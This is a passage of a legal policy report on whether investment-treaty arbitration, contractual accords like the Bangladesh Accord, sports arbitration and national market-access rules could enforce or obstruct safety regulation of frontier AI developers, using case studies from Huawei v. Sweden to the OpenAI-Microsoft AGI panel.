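The other route is indirect expropriation, where a government leaves the investor as the legal owner but destroys most of the investment's value. If a country made a developer disclose its source code, for example, the developer might argue that its trade secrets were now worthless.

The argument that a safety rule violated a developer's expectations looks weak. Tribunals have repeatedly said that investors cannot expect the law to stay the same. The tribunal in the Uruguay case reasoned that, because the harm from smoking was widely understood, a cigarette company could only have expected regulation to get stricter. Frontier developers' own safety frameworks describe the dangers of their models, and several developers have called for regulation, so they would have difficulty arguing that a safety rule surprised them. A developer would have a much stronger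 claim if the government had promised in writing not to impose such a rule, or had applied it only to foreign companies.

Expropriation would be hard to prove too, because tribunals usually require a substantial deprivation of the investment's value. A ban on one model in Country B might not meet that standard if the developer could keep selling its older models there.

### Which developers have a treaty to rely on

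A developer also needs a treaty between its home country and the country that made the rule. The United States has investment treaties in force with about 40 countries, most of them fairly small economies, and some trade agreements that also allow arbitration claims. None of them lets an American company bring such a claim against Germany, France, Britain, Japan or India.

| Developer from | Rule made by | Could it bring a treaty claim? |
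|---|---|---|
| United States | Germany, France, Britain, Japan or India | No treaty that allows one |
| United States | Poland or Romania | Yes, under treaties from the 1990s |
| United States | South Korea | Yes, but with a narrower promise of fair treatment |
| China | Sweden or the Netherlands | Yes |
| France | Germany | EU law forbids it |

An American developer that objected to the EU's AI Act could therefore bring a claim against Poland for enforcing it, but not against Germany. The last row reflects rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* explains that, under those rulings, the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration clause does not cover disputes between a member state and an investor from another member state. Tribunals have often heard such cases anyway, including the second Vattenfall case, but the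 investor may be unable to enforce an award inside the EU.

A company whose home country has no investment treaty with the host state can sometimes gain protection by investing through a subsidiary in a country that does. Freshfields' *AI's industrial revolution* advises clients to structure data centres and chip factories so that investment treaties protect them against adverse regulation. The Australian tobacco case limits this tactic, since Philip Morris lost because it restructured too late. A developer that set up a Dutch holding company today, before any particular government had proposed a rule that affected it, would probably be in time.

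Governments can also be more exposed to arbitration than their own treaties suggest. Many treaties contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises investors treatment as good as any other country's investors receive. In June 2026, the Swedish Supreme Court held that such a clause could cover arbitration itself (*An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent*, 2026). The claimant had relied on Georgia's treaty with Britain, which offered arbitration only at ICSID, where his Georgian nationality barred him from claiming. The clause let him use the wider choice of tribunals in Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg (Wolters Kluwer, *Same but Different*). Some courts read these clauses more narrowly, and much depends on the wording.

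### Whether selling a model is an investment

Treaties protect investments, and usually only those made in the territory of the country being sued. This requirement may be the developer's biggest obstacle, though Eftekhar leaves it to a later article. In the deployment case, customers in Country B use a model that stays on the developer's servers, which could all be in Country A. The developer might have no office, staff or equipment in Country B.

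Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, survey how tribunals have distinguished investment from trade. In *Apotex v. United States*, the tribunal treated a Canadian drug maker's preparation of products in Canada for sale in the United States as trade, not investment. In *Société Générale v. Dominican Republic*, the tribunal accepted loans made from France as investments in the Dominican Republic because their economic effect was there. Lightfoot and colleagues conclude that local customers and revenue can help establish the necessary link to the host state, but that a company operating purely over the internet risks being classed as a trader.

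Their report comes from a research institute and the law firm Cooley, where two of its three authors work. Like the other firms quoted here, Cooley has an interest in telling technology companies that they may have claims. But the report is careful about the uncertainties and acknowledges that no published award has decided whether data counts as an investment.

Data centres easily qualify as protected investments because they are buildings full of expensive equipment. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says a treaty may also protect the loans, land rights, permits and grid connections behind them, depending on its wording. A rule limiting a data centre's water use is therefore more likely to lead to a successful claim than a ban on a dangerous model running elsewhere.

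The licence proposed earlier in this report could weaken Country B's position. Some treaties, such as the one between the United States and Rwanda, list licences among the forms an investment can take. If Country B requires every developer to hold a licence, a company with no other presence in the country might be able to sue when the regulator withdraws it. The licence should state that the regulator can suspend or revoke it when a test result crosses the threshold, so that the developer never acquires a right to keep selling.

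### Security exceptions

Many treaties contain a security exception like the one Argentina invoked after its economy collapsed. Such a clause more naturally covers regulation of a model that can attack water and power systems than regulation of one that gives politically biased answers. Some of these clauses let the government judge what its security requires, while others leave that to the tribunal. Lightfoot and colleagues find that tribunals have generally read these clauses narrowly.

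Tribunals have ruled so differently on security defences that a regulator could not safely predict from their decisions how one would treat a ban on an AI model. In India, a state-owned company, on the government's instructions, cancelled a contract to lease satellite spectrum to an Indian firm called Devas, and foreign shareholders in Devas brought two separate claims against India under different treaties. According to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, one tribunal rejected India's security defence. The other decided that security concerns accounted for 60 percent of the decision to cancel, and reduced the damages. A third tribunal, in *Global Telecom v. Canada*, deferred heavily to the government's view of its own security.

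### Huawei v. Sweden

The closest existing case to a claim over AI concerns mobile networks. On 20 October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred companies bidding for 5G frequencies from installing central equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and required them to remove any they already had by 1 January 2025. A Swedish court upheld the decision, reasoning that only the security police and the military had a full picture of the threats to the country (The Jordan Times, *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban*). An appeal court agreed in June 2022 (Mukherjee, 2022, *Swedish court upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G gear*).

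Huawei had meanwhile filed a claim at ICSID under a 1982 treaty between Sweden and China. Its *Request for Arbitration* (2022) alleges unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation, and calls Sweden's security concerns vague and unsubstantiated. UNCTAD puts the claim at 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, or about $569 million.

Sweden asked the tribunal to rule on its preliminary objections first, which might have ended the case early. The tribunal refused in 2023 because the objections were too closely tied to the main dispute (Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023)). The European Commission applied to make a submission, which Sweden supported and Huawei opposed (ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6*). The tribunal held the hearing in London in late 2024 (ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024)). Both Lightfoot and colleagues and White & Case still described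 the case as pending in 2026, more than four years after it began.

Like Country B, Sweden acted on a risk before anyone had shown harm, using evidence it could not fully publish. But the cases differ in two important ways. Huawei had sold equipment in Sweden for 20 years and employed over 300 engineers and consultants there, so it has a much stronger argument that it had invested in the country. Sweden also named two Chinese companies, which invites a claim of discrimination, especially since Huawei's main rival, Ericsson, is Swedish. A rule that barred any model completing more than 10 of the 50 attacks, whoever made it, would be easier to defend, and Country B could also point to a published score.

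Huawei's claim against Sweden does not seem to have deterred other governments much. White & Case lists restrictions on Huawei in Sweden, the Czech Republic, Britain and Poland, and says that Huawei threatened arbitration against most of these countries. Poland imposed its restrictions in 2025, while the Swedish case was still undecided. Governments may be harder to deter when they believe national security is at stake and have the support of powerful allies. A country that depends on the United States for its defence would find it harder to restrict a dangerous American AI model.

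### Claims over AI so far

Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 disputes between technology companies and governments since 2003, and none is about an AI rule. Most concern cancelled contracts, internet domains or telecoms licences. White & Case names several recent threats, including one by the Chinese camera maker Hikvision after Canada ordered it to stop operating there in 2025, and one by American investors in the online retailer Coupang over South Korea's response to a data breach. None of these threats concerns a rule on AI models either. A confidential claim could exist, but the publicly known cases offer no direct evidence of how a tribunal would treat an AI safety measure.

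Even when a state reverses a measure after an investor threatens arbitration, the threat may not be the cause. In December 2019 Uber told Colombia that it would bring a treaty claim over an order against its ride-hailing service. A few months later a Colombian appeal court revoked the order, and Uber never began the arbitration. The decision was made by a court rather than the government, and the court's reasons may have had nothing to do with the treaty.

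Ordinary courts can also make regulation expensive. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay a telecoms company, TDC NET, about $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment (Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). TDC NET did not need a treaty because it is a Danish firm suing in its own country. Abolishing investor-state arbitration would therefore not end the risk of compensation claims, but the claims would be decided by judges the company had no part in choosing.

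### If a regulator agreed to arbitrate its own orders

A government might also choose to arbitrate with developers. Country B's licence, for example, could let the developer go to a tribunal to challenge a regulator's order to withdraw its model. Developers might ask for this in return for accepting arbitration with residents. Whether it would deter the regulator from acting depends mainly on what remedies the tribunal could grant.

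Suppose the regulator believes there is a 3 percent chance that the model will help someone carry out an attack costing $20 billion, which makes the expected harm $600 million. A ban would cost the developer $400 million in lost profit, so, leaving aside the loss to customers, the ban is worth imposing. Now suppose the tribunal can award the developer its lost profit as damages, and the regulator thinks it has a 30 percent chance of losing. Its expected bill is $120 million, plus the cost of the defence.

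That is still far less than the expected harm, so a regulator that weighed everyone's interests equally would go ahead with the ban. But the money would come from public funds and the regulator would be held responsible, while the harm would fall on other people and would probably never happen. There is a 97% chance that no attack would occur even without the ban, so people would probably never see what the ban had achieved. A cautious official might therefore settle for weaker safeguards.

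If the expected harm were only $50 million, however, the ban would do more damage than good, and the risk of having to pay compensation might usefully deter the regulator, as defenders of compensation rightly argue. But nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack precisely enough to tell the two cases apart, so a tribunal would often be second-guessing a judgement made under great uncertainty.

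The licence could avoid most of this problem by ruling out damages. The tribunal could then only uphold the order, cancel it or send it back to the regulator, much as a court does when it reviews an official decision. As with an appeal, the order should stay in force during the case. The licence could also limit the tribunal to asking whether the regulator had followed its own procedure and could reasonably have reached its conclusion. Courts already review the decisions of medicines and aircraft regulators in roughly this way.

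The tribunal's limits would not stop the developer from also bringing a treaty claim for damages. Country B could make developers waive such claims as a condition of the licence, but the law is unsettled on how far an investor can give up treaty rights in advance, and a parent company might argue that its subsidiary's waiver did not bind it. Country B would therefore also need to change its treaties.

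### Carve-outs

After the tobacco cases, some governments excluded tobacco control from investor-state arbitration or reserved the right to do so. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, allows each member to refuse arbitration over its tobacco control measures, and the version that took effect in 2018 kept the clause. Australia's 2019 investment agreement with Hong Kong, which replaced the treaty Philip Morris had used, excludes such measures from arbitration.

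A carve-out like this is meant to stop a claim at the start, whereas an ordinary exception gives a government a defence but leaves the tribunal to decide whether it applies. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, a Canadian company brought a claim after Colombia restricted mining in a high mountain ecosystem. Under the treaty, nothing prevented the government from taking measures necessary to protect the environment. In 2021 a majority of the tribunal decided that Colombia might still have to pay compensation for such a measure. The company eventually received nothing because it failed to prove its loss, but Colombia had to defend the case for years.

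An AI carve-out would be harder to draft than one for tobacco. Cigarettes are easy to define, and few governments regulate them to help a local technology industry. If a treaty excluded all measures concerning AI, a government could ban foreign chatbots to protect a domestic company and leave the foreign developers without a remedy. If it excluded only measures "necessary for safety", the parties would argue over that phrase before the tribunal, as they would under an exception. A narrower carve-out could cover rules on testing, releasing or withdrawing models, provided the rules apply a published threshold equally to domestic and foreign developers. A tribunal could check those conditions quickly.

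The treaty should also expressly bar investors from using a most-favoured-nation clause to borrow arbitration terms from a treaty without a carve-out. The Swedish ruling of June 2026 makes this precaution more important.

Existing treaties are the larger problem. Governments would have to amend thousands of them one by one or agree on a single convention that changes them all. They tried a single convention for transparency rules, the Mauritius Convention, but few countries have joined it. Leaving a treaty takes time too, as Italy discovered in the Rockhopper case. A country about to regulate frontier AI would do better to start with the few treaties that protect the developers it expects to regulate, including treaties with countries through which those developers have routed their investments.

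Carve-outs also don't protect a regulating government from threats by the developer's home government. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. American companies did not need to bring an arbitration. For a small country planning to restrict an American model, such pressure may be a stronger deterrent than any treaty claim.

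## Where arbitration has enforced public duties on companies

Arbitration has sometimes held private companies or individuals to rules that protect people outside the case. The fullest example comes from the clothing industry.

### A contract between brands and unions

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka full of garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013. At least 1,138 people died, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Within a month, global clothing brands began signing the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies had signed it by 2016.

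Each brand that signed the Bangladesh Accord promised to use its power as a customer over the factories, which did not sign. It had to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs on a fixed schedule, stop buying from any that refused, and agree prices or other terms that let suppliers afford the work. Each brand also helped fund the programme in proportion to how much it produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

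A chief inspector ran the inspections and could not work for the companies, unions or factories at the same time. The steering committee appointed the inspector, but could not interfere with the schedule or the reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to send each report to the factory, the brands and the workers' representatives within two weeks, and publish it within six weeks.

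The contract let the unions bring claims, which individual workers could not do. A dispute went first to the steering committee, which had up to three members from the brands, three from the unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either side could then appeal to binding arbitration.

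The arbitration clause was poorly drafted, naming neither a seat nor an appointing authority. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* noted that the tribunal might be able to review only the committee's errors, but predicted that the parties would manage despite these problems.

### The two Accord arbitrations

In 2016 the unions accused two brands of letting suppliers miss repair deadlines and of failing to agree terms that made the repairs affordable. The steering committee investigated both charges but could not decide either. In one case the brand and union members split three to three.

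The unions began arbitration against the first brand on 8 July and against the second on 11 October. They asked the tribunal to declare a breach, order the brands to put the cost of repairs in escrow, and award hazard pay to the workers.

The brands replied that a deadlocked committee had made no decision, so the unions had nothing to appeal. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), they also complained that the arbitration clause was deficient, but agreed to use the UNCITRAL rules "for the purposes of the current dispute only". A developer determined to avoid a ruling would probably not have agreed to the rules.

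The tribunal was complete on 3 February 2017, 210 days after the first claim. That is more than twice the 95 days estimated earlier for the deployment case under the ordinary rules. In September the tribunal rejected the brands' objection because the contract did not specify what form a committee decision had to take. The unions' first case could then go ahead, almost 14 months after they had filed it.

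In the same order, the tribunal refused to keep the cases entirely confidential. It found that they were neither ordinary commercial disputes nor typical labour disputes, since the Accord covered more than 1,600 factories and two million workers. But it kept the brands' names secret, partly because the Accord promised not to link particular companies to particular factories.

Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. IndustriALL reported that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. That is at most about $13,000 per factory for repairs. The unions did not publish the amount of the first settlement, though IndustriALL described the funds as substantial. Both brands had met the terms of their settlements by June 2018, and the tribunal closed the cases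 in July, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

The cases show that private claimants can use arbitration to make a company pay for other people's safety. But the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken its promise, or what it takes to make repairs "financially feasible", so the next claimant had no ruling on the merits to rely on.

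### What the inspectors achieved

Most of the improvement in factory safety came from inspections and the threat of losing customers. By March 2022, factories had on average fixed 92 percent of the problems found in their first inspections, according to the International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2022). The programme had barred 204 factories from selling to any of the brands, while the unions had taken two brands to arbitration. Inspectors had still not verified a working fire suppression system at 832 factories, and 511 had not finished structural repairs.

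The right to arbitrate may still have mattered, because it gave the brands a reason to drop a factory when the programme required it. Nobody has measured this effect, but what happened after factory owners gained a say in the programme provides some indirect evidence.

In 2018 the Bangladeshi government threatened to shut the Accord's local office. The brands and unions agreed to transfer its work in 2020 to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which factory owners hold a third of the power. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by three campaign groups, argues that enforcement then weakened. The council began giving some factories extra time if they seemed cooperative. It moved 24 factories to the final stage of enforcement, where they lose their customers, in 2021, 12 in 2023, and five in the first ten months of 2024.

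Fewer exclusions could also mean that fewer dangerous factories were left. The campaign groups' shipping records are harder to explain that way. Of 57 factories the council had excluded by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and at least 13 of those were supplying brands that had signed the Accord. The groups want the council restructured, so they are not neutral, but they based these figures on customs data.

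Those brands had a binding duty to stop buying, and the unions could have tried to enforce it. No arbitration over these shipments appears to have become public. An unused right to arbitrate does little to enforce a duty, though the unions may have had good reasons for not using it, since they also negotiate with the brands and sit on the steering committee with them.

The RMG Sustainability Council has continued to inspect factories. According to its *RSC BSA Progress Rate Report* (2026), the council had verified repairs for 81 percent of 156,325 safety findings by June 2026.

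The reforms may also have eventually lowered women's wages. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* compared the garment industry with a combination of other Bangladeshi industries before and after the collapse. Working conditions and women's wages improved at first, but by 2016 women's wages were 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The study covers all the reforms that followed Rana Plaza, so it cannot show how much the Accord contributed.

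### The successor agreements

The brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The 2018 version fixed the arbitration clause by putting the seat in The Hague and having the Permanent Court of Arbitration administer cases. According to the International Accord (2023), the current agreement lasts three years, renews automatically for another three, and has separate programmes for each country. The International Accord's *14 Years Since the Baldia Factory Fire* (2026) reports that 300 companies had signed by September 2026.

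In September 2025 the International Accord was only starting to set up an expert group to draw up a roster of arbitrators and mediators, according to its *Steering Committee Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025). At the same meeting, a brand representative argued that the Accord had no legal relationship with the council that does its inspections in Bangladesh, although the Accord's staff pointed to a cooperation and financing agreement.

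Brands can also leave when an agreement expires. More than 100 had renewed the Pakistan programme by February 2026, but four that buy there, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they did not intend to sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). The unions called this unacceptable but had no legal way to make them sign.

### The Hague Rules

The Accord's parties had to settle the procedure after their dispute began. The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, published in December 2019, offer a ready-made procedure for such disputes. Work on the rules began in 2013, after the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Kiobel* made it much harder for people harmed by companies abroad to sue in American courts (Kriebaum, 2020, *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration*).

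The Hague Rules adapt UNCITRAL's arbitration rules to disputes that affect the public. *Draft BHR Rules*, the consultation version from CILC, the Dutch legal centre that sponsored the project, called for arbitrators with relevant expertise and special arrangements for gathering evidence and protecting witnesses. Mondaq's *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* adds that outsiders can make submissions and that parties must normally disclose who funds them. These provisions would suit the deployment case well, especially if a developer's employee gave evidence.

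No case under the Hague Rules appears to be public, almost seven years after their launch. This is probably because the rules apply only if the parties consent, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft arbitration rules on business and human rights* makes clear, and a company accused of abuse has little reason to consent. BCLP's *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* suggests that governments could require certain businesses to use the rules. Country B could do this through its licence instead of writing a procedure from scratch.

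### Sports arbitration

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne is an arbitral institution, despite its name. Athletes have to accept its authority to compete, and usually do so through their federation's rules or an entry form.

In a typical anti-doping case, a laboratory accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) finds a banned substance in an athlete's sample. A national agency or an international body brings a charge, and the athlete gets a first hearing. Appeals in cases involving international athletes go to CAS. WADA, which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, can also appeal, even if the athlete and the national agency both accept the result.

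On 8 February 2022, during the Beijing Olympics, a laboratory reported a banned heart drug in a sample that Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater, had given in December. Russia's anti-doping agency suspended her, then lifted the suspension a day later. The World Anti-Doping Agency, the International Olympic Committee and the skating federation challenged that decision before a panel that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) had set up for the Games. On 14 February the panel let her skate, partly because keeping her out could do her irreparable harm. In January 2024 a full CAS tribunal banned her for four years, backdated to the day she gave the sample.

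The emergency panel ruled in less than a week, so arbitration can be fast enough for the deployment case. But the panel gave the athlete the benefit of the doubt, and the final ruling came almost two years later. A panel that did the same for a developer would leave the model on sale until the final ruling.

Enforcement is also simpler than under the New York Convention, because sports bodies that have signed the World Anti-Doping Code recognise each other's bans. A banned athlete cannot compete elsewhere, and nobody has to ask a court to enforce the ban.

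In an appeal at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), each side normally picks an arbitrator from the closed list that Claudia Pechstein challenged, and a CAS official chooses the chair. Sports bodies, which are often parties to the appeals, choose most members of the council that draws up the list.

### How courts have limited sports arbitration

Courts have accepted compulsory sports arbitration but now supervise it more strictly. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein won only part of her case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2018. In 2022 Germany's Constitutional Court let her damages claim against the skating federation proceed in the German courts, because the Court of Arbitration for Sport had denied her a public hearing.

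Caster Semenya, a South African runner, challenged rules that required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in certain women's events. CAS upheld the rules in 2019, and Switzerland's supreme court, which reviews CAS awards on narrow grounds, refused to overturn that decision. On 10 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this review had not been thorough enough. White & Case's *European Court of Human Rights delivers final ruling* explains that the judges required "particularly rigorous" scrutiny because the arbitration was compulsory and fundamental civil rights were at stake.

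By 13 votes to four, the European Court of Human Rights held that Caster Semenya's complaints about privacy and discrimination were inadmissible, so it did not decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful. Verfassungsblog's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya's Judicial Marathon* notes that she received €80,000, six years and two Olympic Games after the rules excluded her.

Three weeks later the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club. FIFA, football's world governing body, had punished the club for selling investors a share in its players' transfer rights, and CAS had upheld the punishment. According to White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling*, the court held that compulsory arbitration can be legitimate, but that courts in the EU must be able to check awards about sport as an economic activity against the EU's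 public policy. That policy includes competition law and free movement. *Judgment of the CJEU in the case of RFC Seraing v FIFA*, by the club's lawyers at Dupont-Hissel, adds that the courts must be able to suspend an award immediately. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and "Effective Judicial Review" in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the ruling may let courts intervene outside the usual proceedings to set aside or enforce an award.

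These rulings protect athletes and clubs that had no real choice but to accept arbitration, and a developer that had to accept it to get Country B's licence could try to rely on them too. If Country B were in Europe, its courts might therefore have to review an award more closely than an ordinary commercial one. The developer could also ask for a suspension of any order against its model during the review. Country B could limit the delay by sending every challenge to one court with a short deadline, and by requiring the developer to show that a suspension would not endanger the public.

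### The Novelis merger

Governments sometimes choose arbitration. In September 2019 the US Justice Department sued to stop Novelis, an aluminium producer, from buying its rival Aleris for about $2.6 billion. The dispute depended largely on whether aluminium sheet for car bodies was a separate market. If it competed with steel, as Novelis argued, the merger would harm competition far less.

The two sides put only that question to an arbitrator, Kevin Arquit, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. They agreed in advance that the department would drop its case if Novelis won, and that Novelis would sell Aleris's North American car-body business if the department won. Arquit ruled for the department in March 2020, about six months after the lawsuit began, and Novelis sold the business later that year. It was the first time the department had used arbitration to resolve a merger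 case.

The same approach would work for much of the deployment case. Country B and the developer could ask one technical arbitrator whether the model had completed more than 10 of the 50 attacks under the agreed test conditions, and agree beforehand that the developer would withdraw the model if it had. The arbitrator would not have to judge what level of risk is acceptable.

Novelis agreed to arbitrate because the Justice Department had already sued and might have blocked the whole merger at trial. A court also supervised the sale. Arbitration was a quicker way to settle a case the government could have pursued without it, so *Novelis* is weak evidence of what arbitration could achieve where the government has no such power.

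### Ecuador's environmental counterclaims

Investor-state tribunals have also, in rare cases, made investors pay for breaking public rules. Burlington, an American oil company, and Perenco, a French-controlled one, were partners in two oil fields in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 2008 each brought an ICSID claim against Ecuador after the government sharply raised the state's share of oil revenue. Ecuador counterclaimed for pollution at the fields.

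Both of Ecuador's counterclaims succeeded in part. The *Burlington* tribunal awarded it about $42 million in 2017, mostly for cleaning up contaminated soil and groundwater, and the *Perenco* tribunal awarded it about $54 million in 2019. Ecuador had asked for far more, and it owed the companies several times these sums on their own claims, including about $380 million to Burlington.

The tribunals took unusual care over the facts. The *Burlington* arbitrators travelled to the Amazon to inspect the sites. The *Perenco* tribunal thought the parties' experts had become too partisan, so it appointed an independent expert to take new samples. These cases are good evidence that arbitrators without a scientific background can resolve a technical dispute about harm to the public, although *Perenco* took 11 years.

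Ecuador could counterclaim only because the companies had sued first. Burlington also agreed in 2011 to let the tribunal decide the counterclaims. Other investors have objected to such claims, and some tribunals have refused to hear them. The awards went to the government, and the people living near the oil fields had no part in either case. In the deployment case, Country B could use a counterclaim to enforce the developer's safety promise only if the developer challenged a ban.

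### The OpenAI and Microsoft panel

Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to let outsiders decide a question about a model's capabilities. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. Some of these rights were to end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which its charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The companies therefore had conflicting interests in deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 they announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so.

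Much like the arbitrator in *Novelis*, the panel would have decided one question with consequences fixed in advance. But its question was much harder, because experts disagree about how to measure whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, whereas a tester can count how many of 50 attacks a model completes. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or how it would decide.

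The arrangement seems to have lasted about six months. Under revised terms announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so the panel appears to have nothing left to decide. The panel is not known to have issued a public ruling.

The companies could do this because the panel protected only their own commercial interests. A safety contract between two developers would have the same weakness. If both developers lost interest in outside verification, they could agree to remove it, unless someone else had a right to object.

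### What these cases have in common

Wherever arbitration has worked, an organised body could bring the claim, the duty was fairly precise, an independent party could establish the facts, and the company or athlete had something to lose by walking away.

| | Claimant | What the tribunal had to decide | Source of the facts | Cost of walking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Two union federations | Whether brands had enforced repair deadlines and agreed affordable terms | Independent inspectors | Bad publicity for brands, lost customers for factories |
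| Anti-doping | WADA and sports bodies | Whether an athlete's sample contained a banned substance | Accredited laboratories | The athlete's career |
| *Novelis* | US Justice Department | Whether aluminium car-body sheet was a separate market | Evidence from both sides | A trial that could block the merger |
| Ecuador's counterclaims | The government | Whether pollution exceeded legal limits | Site visits and an independent expert | The companies' own, larger claims |

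These cases are few, and I chose them because arbitration achieved something in each, so they cannot show that these conditions guarantee success. But the Hague Rules and the OpenAI panel suggest that without these conditions, companies may never agree to arbitrate or may be able to abandon the arrangement easily.

### Testing the deployment case against these conditions

The duty in the deployment case is precise enough, since a limit of 10 attacks out of 50 is about as clear as a doping rule. The developer's complaint about the testers' tools resembles an athlete's complaint about a laboratory. Anti-doping rules presume that an accredited laboratory followed the required procedures. To rebut that presumption, the athlete has to show a departure from the procedures that could reasonably have caused the positive result. The anti-doping body must then prove that the departure did not cause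 it.

Country B could adopt the same rule in its licence by publishing the test procedure, including which tools the testers may give the model, and presuming that an approved firm's result was valid. If the procedure allowed the extra tools, the developer's objection would fail at once. Otherwise, the testing firm would have to rerun the attacks without them. The rule would also make it harder for the developer to win by withholding its test logs.

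Independent fact-finding would be harder to secure than it was under the Accord. Factories let its inspectors in because they wanted to keep their customers, but testers currently need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so the licence would have to require access. The Bangladeshi experience suggests that developers should have no vote on how the testing firm operates, and that the firm should not be able to extend a deadline because a developer seems cooperative.

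The residents are not an organised claimant, whereas the unions had staff, money and lawyers before the dispute began and received the inspection reports directly. Country B could appoint an existing body, such as a consumer organisation, to bring claims for the residents and fund it through a levy on licensed developers. WADA is probably a better model for this body than the unions. WADA can appeal when a national agency clears one of its own athletes. Similarly, the safety body should be able to bring a claim even when Country A's regulator is satisfied, and it should have no commercial agreements with the companies it may need to sue.

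The biggest obstacle is that a developer can stop selling in Country B, whereas an athlete cannot practise a sport professionally outside the system. If a developer earned $50 million a year in each of ten small countries, and meeting their safety threshold cost $300 million a year, it would leave any one of them rather than comply. If all ten adopted the same licence and barred any developer that disobeyed an award in one of them, leaving would cost $500 million a year, and complying would be cheaper. Sports bodies achieve the same effect by recognising each other's bans.

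### An accord with the developer's customers

The Bangladesh Accord also suggests a way to proceed without the developer's consent. The unions did not need the factories to sign, because the brands could impose the conditions. Large customers of AI companies could sign a contract with a consumer or labour organisation, promising to buy only from developers that accept independent tests and to stop buying from any that release a model above the threshold. If a customer kept buying from such a developer, the organisation could take that customer to arbitration.

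Big cloud companies would have the most leverage, since many developers rely on their computers, but the largest build frontier models or have invested in companies that do. Governments, banks and power companies would be more independent. They would also need a competition authority's opinion before jointly agreeing to drop a supplier.

A customer accord would not stop the developer from selling to everyone else, and an attacker needs only one account. It would work only if the customers who signed provided so much of the developer's revenue that the developer would withhold the model from everyone.

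Getting companies to sign might be difficult. The brands joined the Accord after more than a thousand people had died. Governments and sports bodies created WADA in 1999, after French customs officers found a leading team's drugs on the way to the 1998 Tour de France. But nobody has yet used the new model in an attack. Power and water companies would be the natural first signatories, because they are potential targets as well as customers.

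## National regulators and control of market access

The clothing brands in Bangladesh had to arbitrate because they had signed a contract. A statute can bind a developer that has signed nothing, so a government that regulates directly does not need the developer's consent. The government still needs leverage over the company, and in the deployment case Country B has much less than Country A.

### How one country's law reaches a foreign developer

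Most countries' main leverage over a foreign company is control over access to their market. A government can set conditions for selling a product on its territory, no matter who made it or where. California, for instance, bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the US Supreme Court let the law stand.

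The EU's AI Act also relies on control of market access. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer based outside the EU normally also has to appoint a representative there.

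A regulator that controls market access can quickly influence a company that wants to stay in that market. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it blocked Italian users at once and restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for.

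A government can also regulate training runs and data centres on its own soil. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations to the US government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A country could go further and require a licence to train a powerful model, but few countries host enough computing power for this to matter.

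The developer's home country has the most leverage because its courts can order a worldwide halt, seize the company's assets and jail executives who disobey. Country A has all of these powers, whereas Country B can only restrict access to its market and would lose that leverage if the developer left.

### What the EU AI Act requires

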